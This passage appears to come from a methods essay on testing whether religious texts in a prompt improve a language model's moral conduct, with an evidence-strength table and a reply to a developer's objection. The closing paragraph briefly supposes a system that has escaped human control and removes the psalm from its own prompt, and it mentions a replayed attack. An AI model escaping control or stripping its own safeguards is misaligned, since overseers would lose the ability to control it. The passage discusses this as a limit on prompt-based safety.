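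As with moderators, researchers have to directly test the difference between the earlier and later effects before saying that the effect has faded, and they need an equivalence test before saying that nothing remains.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| One religious text raises one model's score on a questionnaire, over many runs | This text changes this model's answers to these questions |
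| Many religious texts raise scores compared with no text | Such texts tend to change the answers, but other solemn writing might do the same |
| Many religious texts raise scores more than matched secular and neutral texts, across many scenarios | Religious content affects the model's stated moral judgements |
| A preregistered study with blind grading finds the same difference in what the model does | Religious content affects conduct while the text is in the context |
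| The difference survives distance and pushback | The effect on conduct is robust within a conversation |
| Trained copies show the difference in new conversations | Training has made the change independent of the text |
| The difference survives unrelated training | The change is durable in the weights |
| Independent teams find the same with their own texts and scenarios, on later models | The durable effect is general |

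If a researcher trains a single copy of a model on answers given after one psalm, and the copy stays honest through further training, that is good evidence of a lasting change in the copy but weak evidence about the effects of scripture. Independent replication would strengthen the evidence in any row of the table.

### Isn't a prompt that works enough?

A developer might object that these tests are unnecessary, because a company controls its product's system prompt and can put the same psalm at the start of every conversation. If the product then behaves better, the company needn't care whether Seneca would have worked as well, or how the model would behave without the psalm.

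Much of this is right. The company cares about one prompt, so it doesn't have to treat the psalm as a sample, and the 2τ²/T term disappears. If it ran each of 300 scenarios ten times under the old prompt and ten times under the new one, it could measure the improvement with a standard error of about 1.5 points in only 6,000 runs. It could also skip the new-conversation and retraining tests.

The company would still need the distance and pushback tests, because real conversations are long and real users object. If it chose the psalm from many candidates, it would have to measure the gain on new scenarios, since the psalm's lead probably came partly from the scenarios used to choose it. It should also try a plain instruction, which may well work better, as it did in the replayed Mythos 5 attack. It would have to repeat the testing whenever it changed the model.

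Even then, the company could claim only that its product behaves better with the psalm in its prompt. Customers who build on the model may write their own system prompts, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the psalm. An agent that delegates work to other agents may not pass it on. A system that had escaped human control, the danger that worries Drexel, could presumably remove the psalm from its own prompt.
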